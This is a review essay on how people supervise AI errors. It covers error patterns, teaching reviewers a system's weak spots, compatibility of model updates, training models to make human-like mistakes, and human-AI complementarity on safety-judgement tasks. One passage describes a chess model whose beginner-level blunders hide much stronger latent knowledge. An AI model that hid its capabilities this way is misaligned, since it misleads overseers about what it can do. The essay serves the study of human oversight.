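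In their experiment, a pattern of failing on simple diagrams was probably as easy to notice as a pattern of failing on complex ones, so the two may have been equally clear. The Stall Catchers assistant's errors followed a strong pattern, but most of its users never saw it. To separate the effects of clarity and alignment, Anthis and colleagues propose testing errors that depend on something inconspicuous, such as an unusual character in a label, or that occur at random. They expect a lack of clarity to reduce reliance more than a lack of alignment, but they haven't tested this.

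### Old models and present-day users

Several of these findings come from models that are now far out of date. Dreyfuss and Raux's maths experiments used ChatGPT 3.5, the best model that Vafa and colleagues tested was GPT-4, and the trivia study used weaker systems still. A current model would probably get nearly all of the school maths questions right, so the flat line in ChatGPT's results is weak evidence of how today's models fail. The Stall Catchers and diagram studies are less affected by the age of their models because the researchers decided which errors the AI would make.

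Participants in the maths experiment based their first predictions partly on how hard the questions were for people. They made these predictions before seeing any of ChatGPT's results, so the finding doesn't depend on its actual errors, and a better model would not by itself change the habit. Users also still lack the information they would need to make predictions another way. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use well, because users can't easily tell how reliable it is on a particular task. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) reports that people also misjudge how much time AI saves them.

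However, Vafa and colleagues expect that people may generalise differently as they understand language models better. The diagram study provides slight evidence for this, since five easy failures put off only the people who paid little attention to AI. The others may have heard about chatbots failing at simple things so often that more examples didn't surprise them. Still, it would help supervisors much more to know which easy tasks an AI fails at than to know that it sometimes fails at them.

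## Whether knowing how a system fails improves detection

Knowing where an AI system fails directly helps a supervisor with only the first step in correcting a mistake, which is to expect a failure in the case in front of her. She still has to look for the failure, recognise it, and act against the system's advice.

Suppose a reviewer expects 60% of a system's failures and checks 80% of the ones she expects. She spots the mistake in 70% of those checks and overrules the system 90% of the time when she spots one. Her detection rate is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 30%. If training taught her to expect every failure, the rate would rise to only about 50%. Catching a plausible error usually takes all four steps, but some errors don't require them all because they are obvious at a glance, such as an answer about baby food to a question about car seats.

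### Where the chain breaks

People stop expecting errors when errors are rare, as some of the test-track drivers seem to have done after half an hour of faultless automation. Constant warnings are a weak remedy. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that users can grow desensitised to disclaimers, and a disclaimer on every answer doesn't help them tell which answers to doubt.

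Looking for errors takes time, so a supervisor may expect a failure and still reasonably decide not to check. If a check takes ten minutes and a missed error takes two hours to fix, checking saves time only if the chance of an error is above 10/120, or about 8%. A reviewer might correctly learn that an AI gets 5% of tables wrong and only 1% of paragraphs, but this wouldn't change what she does, because both rates are below 8%.

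A reviewer who does check the output may still find it convincing. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a language model's answer can be partly correct, and that models tend to agree with their users. People may then take the answer as definitive, especially when it matches what they already believed. If the model was echoing the reviewer's opinion, comparing the answer with that opinion is not an independent check.

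Radiologists can also be blamed for overruling the AI, since dismissing a correct mark means ignoring a written warning, while following up a false one is only being careful. That is why two readers in the aneurysm study felt obliged to follow up marks they doubted. The second readers in the mammography study had read about the program's common failures but still left about half of the errors uncorrected.

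### A game about one machine's mistakes

Bansal and colleagues, whose *Beyond Accuracy* supplied the term "error boundary", built a game that isolates the first step. The player works on an assembly line and decides whether each object is defective. An AI called Marvin recommends an answer, and the player can either accept it or press a "compute" button that always gives the right answer. The player earns 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, loses 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earns nothing for computing.

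The researchers generated the right answers at random, so nobody could become good at spotting defects. Players could only learn when Marvin was wrong. If Marvin has a chance p of being right about an object, accepting its advice earns on average

4p − 16(1 − p) = 20p − 16 cents

which is positive only when p is above 80%. With a Marvin that is right on 80 of 100 objects, a player who always accepts would expect to end with nothing, and so would a player who always computes. A player who knows exactly which 20 objects to compute earns $3.20.

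Marvin's failures followed a rule about visible features, such as failing on every small circle. Players generally got closer to the best possible score as they played, but often indirectly. One worker lost money on a small red circle and learned to distrust those, then lost more on small blue ones. The worker took about 45 rounds, and several more losses, to learn that Marvin failed on small circles of any colour.

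The researchers varied the rule in several ways:

- With two separate rules (red squares, and also small circles), players earned less than with one.
- Showing more features of each object generally lowered scores, because there were more possible rules to consider.
- Adding a condition to a single rule raised scores. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the errors becoming more specific, so a longer description isn't always harder to use.
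- When Marvin failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule, and never on others, players still improved, but more slowly.
- When Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and on 15% of the rest, players hardly improved. About half of them made the right choice in a typical round, although anyone who knew the rule would have been right at least 85% of the time.

The last condition also offered the smallest reward for learning the rule. Even a player who knew it would have earned only about one cent on average by accepting advice on the safer objects, and would occasionally have lost 16 cents. Some players may have given up on Marvin for that reason. The researchers also excluded the worst-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who weren't trying, which probably removed some who tried but failed to learn.

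These results support the idea that people supervise better when a system's errors follow a simple and reliable rule. But they come from a game in which the other steps of supervision work perfectly. The compute button finds every error, players don't have to recognise errors themselves, and nobody gets into trouble for pressing the button.

### Teaching people the weak spots

If people learn an error boundary slowly from experience, it makes sense to teach it to them. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) tried this in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, using questions about Wikipedia passages. Their simulated AI was always right on some topics, such as music or football, and always wrong on others. Fifty people worked through nine chosen examples. After each one, they saw the right answer, the AI's answer and two contrasting cases, then wrote a lesson about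 when to trust the AI. In the test, they could see their lessons on the screen, and they either answered each question themselves or handed it to the AI without seeing its answer.

Half of them wrote accurate lessons, and the rest wrote lessons that were too broad ("AI is good at people") or irrelevant. The scores below measure how closely an answer's words match the correct answer, out of 100.

| | Accurate lessons | Inaccurate lessons |
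|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.8 | 53.5 |
| Questions they answered themselves | 73.9 | 60.6 |
| Questions they handed to the AI | 53.4 | 50.0 |

The people with accurate lessons did better overall, but they chose which questions to hand over only slightly better than at random. The AI scored 53.4 on the questions they handed over (bottom row), and it would have scored 46.7 if it had answered everything. Someone who followed an accurate lesson would hand over only the topics the AI was good at, and the AI's score on those would be close to 100. These people knew the rule and had it in front of them, but often didn't follow it. Some may have handed over any question they couldn't answer because they expected to get it wrong anyway. Much of their advantage came from their own answers, so they may have been better readers, who were also better at working out the lesson.

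Two years later, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, gave people rules about when to rely on the AI, so they didn't have to work them out themselves. Software searched for groups of cases where people relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model described each group in plain words. People learned these rules through examples before judging whether blurred photographs of roads contained a traffic light.

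People and the AI were each right about 79% of the time on their own. Working together, they were right 77% of the time without the lessons and 83% with them. The lessons also made people faster. Part of the gain in accuracy probably came from people accepting more right answers rather than rejecting more wrong ones, since the trained group chose the AI's answer for 26% of the pictures, compared with 17% in the untrained group.

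The same method made no difference on multiple-choice exam questions, where teams scored about 75% with or without it. Mozannar and colleagues think this is partly because the AI, GPT-3.5, was far better than the participants and its explanations often included expressions of uncertainty. Participants in both experiments had also seen a card with the AI's accuracy on different kinds of case, so even the untrained groups knew something about its weaknesses.

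### Catching errors or trusting the rest

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) separates the two kinds of gain. About 200 people classified hotel reviews as real or fake, satellite images by type of landscape, or birds by species. Each person saw 30 cases. The simulated AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary cases but only 3 of the 10 from two groups where it was weak. For cases in those groups, some participants saw a short note, such as a statement that the AI was 20% accurate on that type of case.

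With the birds, the notes helped people catch the AI's errors. One group on which the AI did poorly consisted of two similar woodpeckers. People could tell them apart reasonably well on their own, did significantly worse when they saw the AI's wrong suggestions, and recovered when a note warned them. The warning mostly undid damage the AI had caused, and it could do so because people already had the skill to find the right answer.

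With the reviews, people who saw the AI's answers and the notes were more accurate than people working without the AI, but the gain came from the ordinary cases. They did no better on the weak groups, where the notes appeared, even though a review is either real or fake and reversing the AI's answer in the weaker group would have been right four times out of five. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* suggests that the notes weren't actionable enough, and that participants didn't know whether to override an answer even when they knew it was probably wrong. Participants could barely tell fake reviews from real ones without the AI (56% right, where guessing gives 50%), and they seem to have been reluctant to reject an answer without seeing what was wrong with it.

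The notes also made people rely on the AI more in the cases not marked as risky, because it seemed more dependable there. That was mostly good in this experiment, since the AI made one error in 20 ordinary cases. It would be dangerous if the list of weaknesses were incomplete, because people would be less alert to the ones nobody had found. In the satellite task, where people were already about 90% accurate alone, neither the AI nor the notes made a significant difference overall.

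An AI can also show how likely it is to be right in each case. Dorsch and Moll (2024), in *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems*, review an experiment in which people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Showing the AI's confidence helped people follow its more reliable predictions, but didn't make their final answers significantly more accurate. The cases where the AI was unsure were hard for people too, and a supervisor gains little from correctly doubting the AI if her own answer is just as likely to be wrong.

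Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, compared how likely the person and the AI each were to be right on a given case. For each participant, they fitted a set of rules to some of her predictions, let her correct the rules, and then estimated how often she would be right on similar cases. A person with a 50% chance of being right should accept the answer of an AI with a 60% chance, but showing her only the AI's low confidence would nudge her to reject it. In an experiment with 293 people, three ways of using this comparison led to more appropriate reliance than showing the AI's confidence alone, especially when the AI was wrong. This is some of the better evidence that information about reliability helps people resist errors, but the participants didn't have to learn which cases the AI gets wrong, because the software worked out whom to trust each time.

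Sometimes a person who knows what triggers an error can prevent it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a battle game in which researchers planted failures in the AI that commanded a player's units. One version stopped attacking if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this could use their own units to draw enemies out of that corner. They didn't have to recognise a wrong output or overrule advice, so most of the chain didn't apply.

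### Beliefs and detection in the same people

To find out whether knowing more about how a system fails improves detection, researchers need to measure both in the same people, but few experiments do. *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026) says that little earlier research has even compared different patterns of AI error. In the diagram experiment, Anthis and colleagues asked participants to predict whether the tool would succeed on each example, but then measured how much they relied on it rather than whether they caught its mistakes.

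*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) comes closer to testing this. It examines why attempts to teach people about language models' failures had disappointed. The researchers grouped the questions in two datasets by their labels and found sizeable groups on which a model often failed, so there were patterns to teach. In a user study, teaching helped people anticipate the model's errors, but the study did not show that it made the person and model together more accurate. The researchers conclude that anticipation is the better measure of teaching. That is fair for assessing the lesson, but a supervisor's employer will care about the errors that go undetected.

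The clearest recent test, *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026), produced a worse result. In the study, 48 people with little experience of AI writing tools wrote a cover letter with an assistant that suggested the next sentence. Some watched a short video on how to use the assistant, and others watched a longer one that also explained how it worked. The researchers planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some of the suggestions and expected the group that watched the longer video to let fewer of them through.

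The longer video improved people's understanding, as measured by a quiz. But its viewers accepted more flawed suggestions relative to the length of their letters, and their finished letters contained more mistakes. They also tended to find the assistant easier to use. Rismani and colleagues suggest that the video may have made the assistant seem more competent and led people to trust it too much, or that these participants paid more attention to a sentence's meaning than to its spelling.

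The result is fragile because the comparison of accepted suggestions was exploratory, and the difference in the share that contained errors was not quite significant. In a pilot with eight people, the difference was reversed, with errors in 11% of the suggestions the better-informed group accepted and 22% of those the other group accepted. Nearly everyone noticed that the assistant made mistakes, so the groups differed in what they did about particular sentences.

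Learning how a writing assistant works is also different from learning when it fails. Knowing how a language model works wouldn't lead someone to expect spelling mistakes that a researcher had inserted by hand. The better-informed drivers in the AAA Foundation's simulator study, who responded sooner, had learned about specific situations in which cruise control misses a hazard. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* likewise argues that people need to study how a system behaves as well as understand the technology. Players in that study with better estimates of the AI's abilities won more often, though good players may also have been better at working out what the AI could do.

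### When an update makes the knowledge stale

A supervisor who has learned where a system fails may lose that advantage when the system is updated. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor whose AI predicts which patients will soon be back in hospital. The AI is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients, and nobody tells her.

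Suppose she has 1,000 patients, 400 of them elderly. The old version makes errors only on younger patients, so she checks those 600 predictions carefully, catches every error, and accepts the other 400. The table compares two possible updates.

| | Old version | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 950 | 980 | 970 |
| Errors on younger patients, whom she checks | 50 | 0 | 30 |
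| Errors on elderly patients, where she trusts the AI | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Errors that get past her | 0 | 20 | 0 |

Update A is the most accurate of the three but the only one that harms her patients. She also spends time checking 600 predictions that no longer need checking. Update B makes only errors that the old version also made, so her habits still work.

Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score:

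compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

Update B gets all of the old version's 950 correct cases right, so its score is 950/950, or 1. Update A gets 20 of them wrong, so its score is 930/950, or about 0.98. This is close to 1, but it is the lowest score possible for two versions with these accuracies. The score reaches zero only if the new version fails on every case the old one got right. Bansal and colleagues incorrectly write that it is zero if all the errors are new, but all of update A's errors are new and it still scores about 0.98. With accurate systems, it helps to look as well at the share of the new version's errors that the old version didn't make, which is 100% for update A and zero for update B.

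They tested the effect of updates by raising Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% halfway through a 150-round game. In one group, Marvin's new errors were a subset of the old ones. For example, if it had failed on blue squares, it now failed only on small blue squares. This group's scores improved. In another group, the update introduced errors on objects that players had learned to trust Marvin with. These players did worse than players whose Marvin was never updated, because they had to learn again which objects Marvin got wrong and lost 16 cents for each mistake.

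Updates aren't compatible by default, meaning that a new version of a program can fail on cases the old version got right. Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of programs to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, using 200 examples for the first program in each pair and 5,000 for the second. The second program was always better overall, but it got right only 40% to 76% of the cases that the first had got right. Few real updates involve 25 times as much data, so these scores may be unusually low.

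### Penalising new errors

A developer can make an update more compatible by changing how it learns. During training, a program receives a penalty, called the loss, that grows as it gives the right answer a lower probability. Bansal and colleagues add a second penalty, which they call dissonance:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × dissonance

Dissonance equals the ordinary loss on cases that the old version got right, and zero on all others. The developer chooses λ, the weight on new errors. Each case that users might have learned to trust therefore counts 1 + λ times in the total loss. For example, if the new version gives the right answer a probability of 20%, the ordinary loss is −ln(0.2), or about 1.6. With λ set to 1, the total is 1.6 if the old version got the case wrong and 3.2 if it got the case right.

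The developer doesn't need to know what any particular user trusts, because the penalty covers every case the old version got right. Bansal and colleagues also tried training the new version to imitate the old one's probabilities, but that also encourages it to copy the old version's mistakes.

*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) explains that a higher λ will probably raise compatibility and lower accuracy, because it forces the new version to predict more like the old one. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, the first gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly, while later gains reduced it much more. So a developer could avoid some of the new errors with little loss of accuracy, but would have to decide how much accuracy to give up to avoid the rest.

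This matters more in 2026, when leading companies release new models within weeks of one another. Suppose a reviewer reads 50 outputs a day from a model that is wrong 1% of the time. She would see about ten errors in a month of 20 working days, and she would learn from them only if someone told her about each one. Ten errors with immediate feedback were too few for most Stall Catchers volunteers. The reviewer may well be working with a different model by the time she has seen enough errors to notice a pattern.

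The training penalty is also harder to apply to these models. Bansal and colleagues used programs that answer yes or no, so it was clear whether the old version was right. A research report or a long piece of code can be right in some respects and wrong in others, so a developer would first have to decide what counts as a new error.

Organisations that use AI can do something similar without the developer's help. They can keep their own past cases with known answers, run each new version on them, and show reviewers the cases that the previous version got right and the new one gets wrong. This would reveal common faults quickly, but a set of 300 randomly chosen cases would have about a three in four chance of missing a new fault that affects one case in a thousand.

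## The case for training AI to fail as people do

A reviewer who has learned one model's weak spots may have to start again when the next version arrives, but what she has learned about human mistakes over years of school and work stays useful. Institutions have built procedures on the same knowledge. If AI systems made mistakes the way people do, supervisors wouldn't need a list of each new model's failures, and organisations could check the AI's work with the routines they already use for staff.

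Schneier and Sanders make this argument most directly. They argue that well-tested ways of correcting human mistakes, such as copyediting, double-entry bookkeeping and appeal courts, would work on AI output to the extent that its mistakes are human-like. They therefore recommend research to "engineer LLMs that make more human-like mistakes", as well as research on new checks for the mistakes that language models make now. They suggest doing this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Training would penalise a mistake more heavily the less intelligible it was to people.

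Vision researchers have similar hopes. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, argue that making models more human-like would solve the problem of their unpredictability. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, want to turn dangerous failures into "mild and intelligible mistakes".

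### Copying human errors or removing strange ones

These proposals combine two goals. The strong goal is to reproduce human errors, so that the system fails where people fail. The weak goal is to remove errors that no person would make, without adding human errors.

Suppose a program labels 1,000 photographs of pets. It gets the breed wrong in 30 of them, mistaking a husky for a malamute, for example, and confuses cats with dogs in another ten. People get the breed wrong in 100 and never confuse the species. A program that met the weak target would make only the 30 breed errors, while one that met the strong target would make the same 100 errors as people. A supervisor who checks only the easily confused breeds would be checking where the errors are with either program, but she would have more than three times as many to find with the second.

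Wolff and colleagues, who blurred pictures to bring a vision model closer to people, note that few researchers have trained directly for error consistency. They tried it with a filter that alters each picture before the model sees it. They worked out which pattern of right and wrong answers would agree best with people's, then trained the filter to produce it. Training rewarded the correct label on pictures the model was meant to get right, and the most probable wrong label on the rest. The model's error consistency with people, measured by kappa, rose from 0.28 to 0.38, slightly more than with a plain blur, while its accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. They trained and tested the filter on the same pictures, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

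### Learning from people's disagreements

Ordinary training gives each picture one correct label. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) used the whole spread of human answers instead. They asked people to sort 10,000 tiny photographs into ten categories, such as cat, dog and truck, and collected 511,400 judgements, about 51 for each photograph. They trained eight kinds of network on these answers and compared them with the same networks trained on single labels.

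With a single label, the ordinary loss is −ln(probability of the correct answer). With the spread of answers, every answer counts in proportion to the share of people who gave it. If 80% of people recognise a cat and 20% take it for a dog, the loss is

−0.8 × ln(probability of cat) − 0.2 × ln(probability of dog)

The table shows both losses for three networks looking at this picture.

| Network's probabilities | Loss with the single label "cat" | Loss with the spread of human answers |
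|---|---|---|
| Cat 98%, dog 1%, truck 1% | 0.02 | 0.94 |
| Cat 79%, dog 20%, truck 1% | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Cat 79%, dog 1%, truck 20% | 0.24 | 1.11 |

Measured against the single label, the most confident network does best, and a leaning towards "truck" counts the same as a leaning towards "dog". The network that does best against the human answers is about as unsure as people are, and between the same two animals.

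All three networks would still answer "cat", so learning that 20% of people misread this picture doesn't teach a network to misread it. But if 60% of people had said "dog", a network would get the lowest loss by also preferring "dog", so training would teach it the human mistake. The method therefore trains toward the weak target on pictures that most people get right and toward the strong target on the few that most people get wrong.

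Accuracy rose slightly, from 83.5% to 84.5% on other photographs from the same collection and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a harder set in which, for instance, a zebra counted as a horse. The networks also became much less confident when they were wrong but only slightly less confident when they were right, which made low confidence a more useful warning of error. Their probabilities matched people's answers more closely, but that doesn't show how many of their errors fell on the photographs that people misread.

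The method requires many people to judge each case. Peterson and colleagues paid online workers $1.50 each to label 200 photographs. Having fifty radiologists read each scan would cost far more.

### Features and similarity

A network may recognise an animal partly from the background, and then fail when the animal appears somewhere unusual. Fel and colleagues tried to prevent this by training networks to use the same parts of a picture as people. Their data came from an online game in which players marked the parts that they thought would help someone recognise the object, often an animal's face or the working end of a tool. This produced maps for nearly 200,000 pictures. A second map shows which pixels most affect the network's answer, and training penalises the difference between the two. Leaving out a standard term that keeps the network's internal values small, the loss is

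total loss = ordinary loss + λ × difference between the human map and the network's map

Without this penalty, the best networks' maps were becoming less like people's. Fel and colleagues compared 84 networks and scored how well their maps matched people's, where 100% meant that a network matched people as well as people matched one another. The highest score was 38%, and the most accurate network scored only 22%. With the penalty, one vision transformer's score rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy improved by 4%. Another network became much more human-like, but its accuracy hardly improved.

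Fel and colleagues also hid parts of pictures and asked people and networks whether each one showed an animal. As more of the picture became visible, the retrained transformer's accuracy rose more like people's, although its training hadn't required this. These tests compare what people and networks look at and how much they need to see. They don't compare which pictures each gets wrong, and two observers can both look at an animal's face and name different animals.

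*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) is about what models treat as similar. One model in the paper placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of texture, colour or background. A model like that could easily mistake a lizard for a fruit, which few people would do.

To change this, they used data from people who looked at three pictures at a time and picked the odd one out. They adjusted one model to predict these choices, used it to generate a much larger set of simulated choices, and trained other vision models to agree with those. They then tested the trained models against new choices from 473 people. When the three pictures showed very different kinds of things, the models had agreed with the majority of people 36% to 57% of the time before training, where guessing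 would give 33%. After training, the models agreed 66% to 69% of the time.

The models' uncertainty also became more like people's. On the same kind of question, its correlation with people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. A diagnostic program that behaved like this would report uncertainty about more of the cases that its supervisor found difficult.

Accuracy mostly improved too. When models had to learn categories from one example of each, they did better in 32 of 40 comparisons. They also gained up to 9.5 percentage points on a set of photographs that models tend to misclassify and people classify more accurately. This is some of the best evidence for the weak target, since people probably would not have made many of the errors that disappeared. But the main results don't show whether people also misclassify the pictures that the models still got wrong. Muttenthaler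 and colleagues warn that human judgement has many flaws, and hope that models can learn from people "without adopting human imperfections".

### Targeting the worst errors

Developers can also pursue the weak target without human answers, by deciding in advance which mistakes are worst. *Making Better Mistakes* (2019) uses a tree of categories in which confusing two breeds of dog is a smaller mistake than confusing a dog with a truck. It reports a trade-off between making fewer mistakes and making milder ones, and *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) describes the same trade-off in earlier methods.

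The average severity of mistakes can be a misleading measure of progress. *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (2021) found that some models trained to make milder mistakes improved their average largely by adding mild mistakes, while their severe ones remained. For example, a program that makes ten severe and ten mild errors could add 20 more mild ones. The severe share would fall from a half to a quarter, but the supervisor would still have to catch the same ten severe errors, now among 40 errors instead of 20.

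Counting the severe errors themselves is therefore better. *Risk-Calibrated Learning* (2026), also by Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, penalises a program more heavily for dangerous mistakes, such as calling a malignant tumour benign. This lowered the rate of critical errors compared with other training methods, with reductions ranging from 20% on breast tissue to 92% on prostate tissue.

In their work on targeted correction, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates leave the original model unchanged and change some of its answers afterwards. A small program uses the probabilities the model gave to each label to predict whether its answer is wrong. If so, another program predicts whether the mistake crosses a major boundary, such as the one between cat and dog or between benign and malignant. If it does, the system switches to the most likely label on the other side. It does not change suspected errors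 within a group, such as mistaking one breed of dog for another.

| Images | Errors across the boundary | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 1,843 before, 1,702 after | 76.9% before, 77.6% after |
| Skin lesions | 220 before, 145 after | 79.2% before, 83.5% after |
| Prostate tissue | 191 before, 167 after | 68.4% before, 69.2% after |

Accuracy rose in all three tests, even though the error detector was often mistaken. About a third of the skin diagnoses it flagged as errors were actually correct, as were about half of the prostate diagnoses.

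Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates call every error across the benign-malignant boundary "non-human", but they acknowledge that people make some of these errors on skin lesions too. In this test, the label is closer to "dangerous", though that still combines false alarms with missed cancers. The whole improvement came from false alarms, which fell from 153 to 75, while malignant lesions called benign rose from 67 to 70. A dermatologist who heard that dangerous errors had fallen by 34% might wrongly conclude that the system now misses fewer cancers. On prostate tissue, it did miss fewer malignant samples, 115 compared with 136 before. The tests include no human readers, so they can't show whether the remaining errors overlap more with people's.

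### Chess programs that play like people

Work on chess has come closest to the strong target. Websites have recorded billions of human moves, every player has a rating, and strong chess programs can measure how bad each mistake was. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) used such records to train Maia, a program that predicts the move a person would make rather than the best move. Maia has nine versions, each trained on 12 million games between players of similar strength.

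Maia predicted 46% to 53% of human moves, depending on the version and the players' strength. That is impressive given that a player has over 30 moves to choose from on average, according to *Modeling the Centaur* (2024). *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best current version, Maia-3, reaches 57.1%, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2. A perfect score is probably impossible, because two equally strong players often choose different moves in the same position.

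Weakening a strong chess program doesn't by itself produce human errors. The weakened program may make as many mistakes as a beginner, but quite different ones. McIlroy-Young and colleagues limited how many moves ahead Stockfish could search, the usual way to give people an easier opponent. None of these versions predicted more than about 41% of human moves, and the strongest version was generally best at predicting even weak players' moves.

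They also trained a separate network to predict whether a player was about to blunder, defined as making a move that lowers the chance of winning by at least ten percentage points. It was right 71.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Another network predicted, with 76.9% accuracy, whether more than a tenth of players would blunder in positions that had come up repeatedly. So human error is fairly predictable when there are enough examples to learn from, but few workplaces have records of decisions as extensive as those in chess.

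Language models can learn to copy people's mistakes too. Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, trained models to give the wrong answer that a student with a particular misconception would give, so that trainee teachers could practise on them. Software for chess practice and teacher training is meant to make human errors, but a hospital is unlikely to want software that misses the same fractures as its radiologists.

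### Accuracy, blind spots and trust

An AI that is already more accurate than people loses accuracy when it is trained to copy their errors. Accuracy rose in most of the experiments on human labels, features, similarity and targeted correction because those methods mainly removed errors. It fell when Wolff and colleagues trained a filter to match people's errors, because the model was already more accurate than people. They argue that the conflict between accuracy and matching human errors is fundamental, because a machine with superhuman accuracy must use information that people don't.

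A supervisor would have to catch many more errors to make up for this. Before Wolff and colleagues added the filter, their model made 22 errors per 100 pictures. If a supervisor had caught half of them, she would have missed 11. With the filter, the model made 27 errors, so she would have to catch 16 of them, or 59%, to miss no more than before. The share she must catch rises as AI improves. On the easy questions of *Humanity's First Exam*, people's error rate was roughly four times that of the best model. If that model copied people's errors, a supervisor who now catches half of its mistakes would have to catch about 88%.

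A supervisor may also overlook the errors that she would make herself. In the mammography study by Sossavi and colleagues, readers corrected far fewer of the AI's false alarms on benign masses, which can look like tumours, than on coarse calcium deposits. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how human-like the errors were, and none of the papers on training tested whether people overlook errors like their own. Still, it suggests that supervisors can miss a plausible mistake even when it is easy to foresee.

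Supporters of human-like errors can reply that good procedures don't depend on one person noticing a mistake. A nurse who counts the instruments will notice one is missing even if the surgeon forgot it. In double-entry bookkeeping, a wrong figure on one side leaves the totals unequal. But these checks also catch bizarre errors, since the books won't balance whether a clerk or an AI entered the wrong figure. Human-like errors would mainly help with checks that rely on guessing where the mistakes are, as when an editor finds one wrong date and checks the others more carefully.

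Human-like errors may also give a false impression of what a system knows. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a chess model that can imitate players at different skill levels without any change to its underlying network. They chose positions where it blundered when imitating a beginner but found the best move when imitating an expert. A beginner who leaves a piece undefended has often not seen the threat, but Maia-2's internal state contained information about threats and roughly 171 other features of the position at every level it imitated. Simple classifiers could extract this information with about 96% accuracy.

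Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the network's last layer, which turns this information into a move. In the lowest band of playing strength, Maia-2 then found the best move 82.8% of the time, up from 14.4%. This shows that the knowledge needed for much better play was already in the network. It doesn't show that Maia-2 had already identified the best moves, because the retraining taught it which they were. Someone who judged the program by its beginner's mistakes would badly underestimate what it could do after a small change. Whether language models that imitate novices work in the same way remains to be tested.

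Supervisors could also trust such a system too much. In the experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, parents kept more trust in a chatbot after human-like mistakes than after stranger but about equally useless ones. Training that only made errors look more human could raise trust without making the answers better. It would also encourage human projection, which would be risky if a few strange errors remained after training.

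None of these papers measured whether human-like training raises supervisors' detection rates. They tested models, and some compared the models with people working separately, but none had people review the retrained systems' output. A direct test would give reviewers the work of two equally accurate systems, only one of which made human-like errors, and count the errors they corrected and the correct answers they overruled.

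Making AI errors more human-like could raise or lower the share of failures a reviewer catches. The reviewer from the earlier example expects 60% of a system's failures, spots 70% of the ones she checks and catches about 30% overall. If the errors became more human-like, she might expect 90% of them but spot only 47% of the ones she checked, because they looked more plausible. She would still catch about 30% overall.

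## The case for errors that differ from ours, or are simply predictable

If an AI made exactly the mistakes its supervisor would make, she could never correct them using her own judgement. Some researchers therefore hope that people and AI systems will err on different cases, so that the two together do better than either alone. They call this complementarity. Another view is that the resemblance hardly matters, as long as the supervisor knows when to expect the AI's errors.

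### How much people and AI could correct each other

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how much there is to gain on tasks like those an AI supervisor does. They collected 3,957 items from eight datasets. Each item required judging whether an AI assistant's last message was deceptive, deciding whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task, or answering a factual question. They recruited 416 people online and took the most common answer of three people on each item. They compared these answers with those of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, neither of which is now among the strongest models.

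The opportunity is the share of items that only the people get right, and the risk is the share that only the AI gets right. The table shows these shares for Sonnet when people worked without help.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

Someone who always knew whose answer to take would be right whenever either was:

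accuracy with perfect selection = AI accuracy + opportunity = 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%

The gain over the better of the two is always the smaller of the opportunity and the risk, which here is 12.7 points.

The potential gain from choosing between people's answers and Sonnet's depends on how much their errors overlap. If the errors had been unrelated, people would have been right on 62.5% of the items Sonnet got wrong, and perfect selection would have reached 87.0% accuracy. If Sonnet had erred only on items that people also got wrong, even perfect selection would have reached only 65.3%. Making an AI's errors more human-like without making it more accurate would therefore lose some or all of this gain.

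People and Sonnet differed partly because people were more cautious. On household tasks that spelled out the objects and actions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. On safe tasks, Sonnet correctly accepted 15 that people refused, and people accepted one that Sonnet refused.

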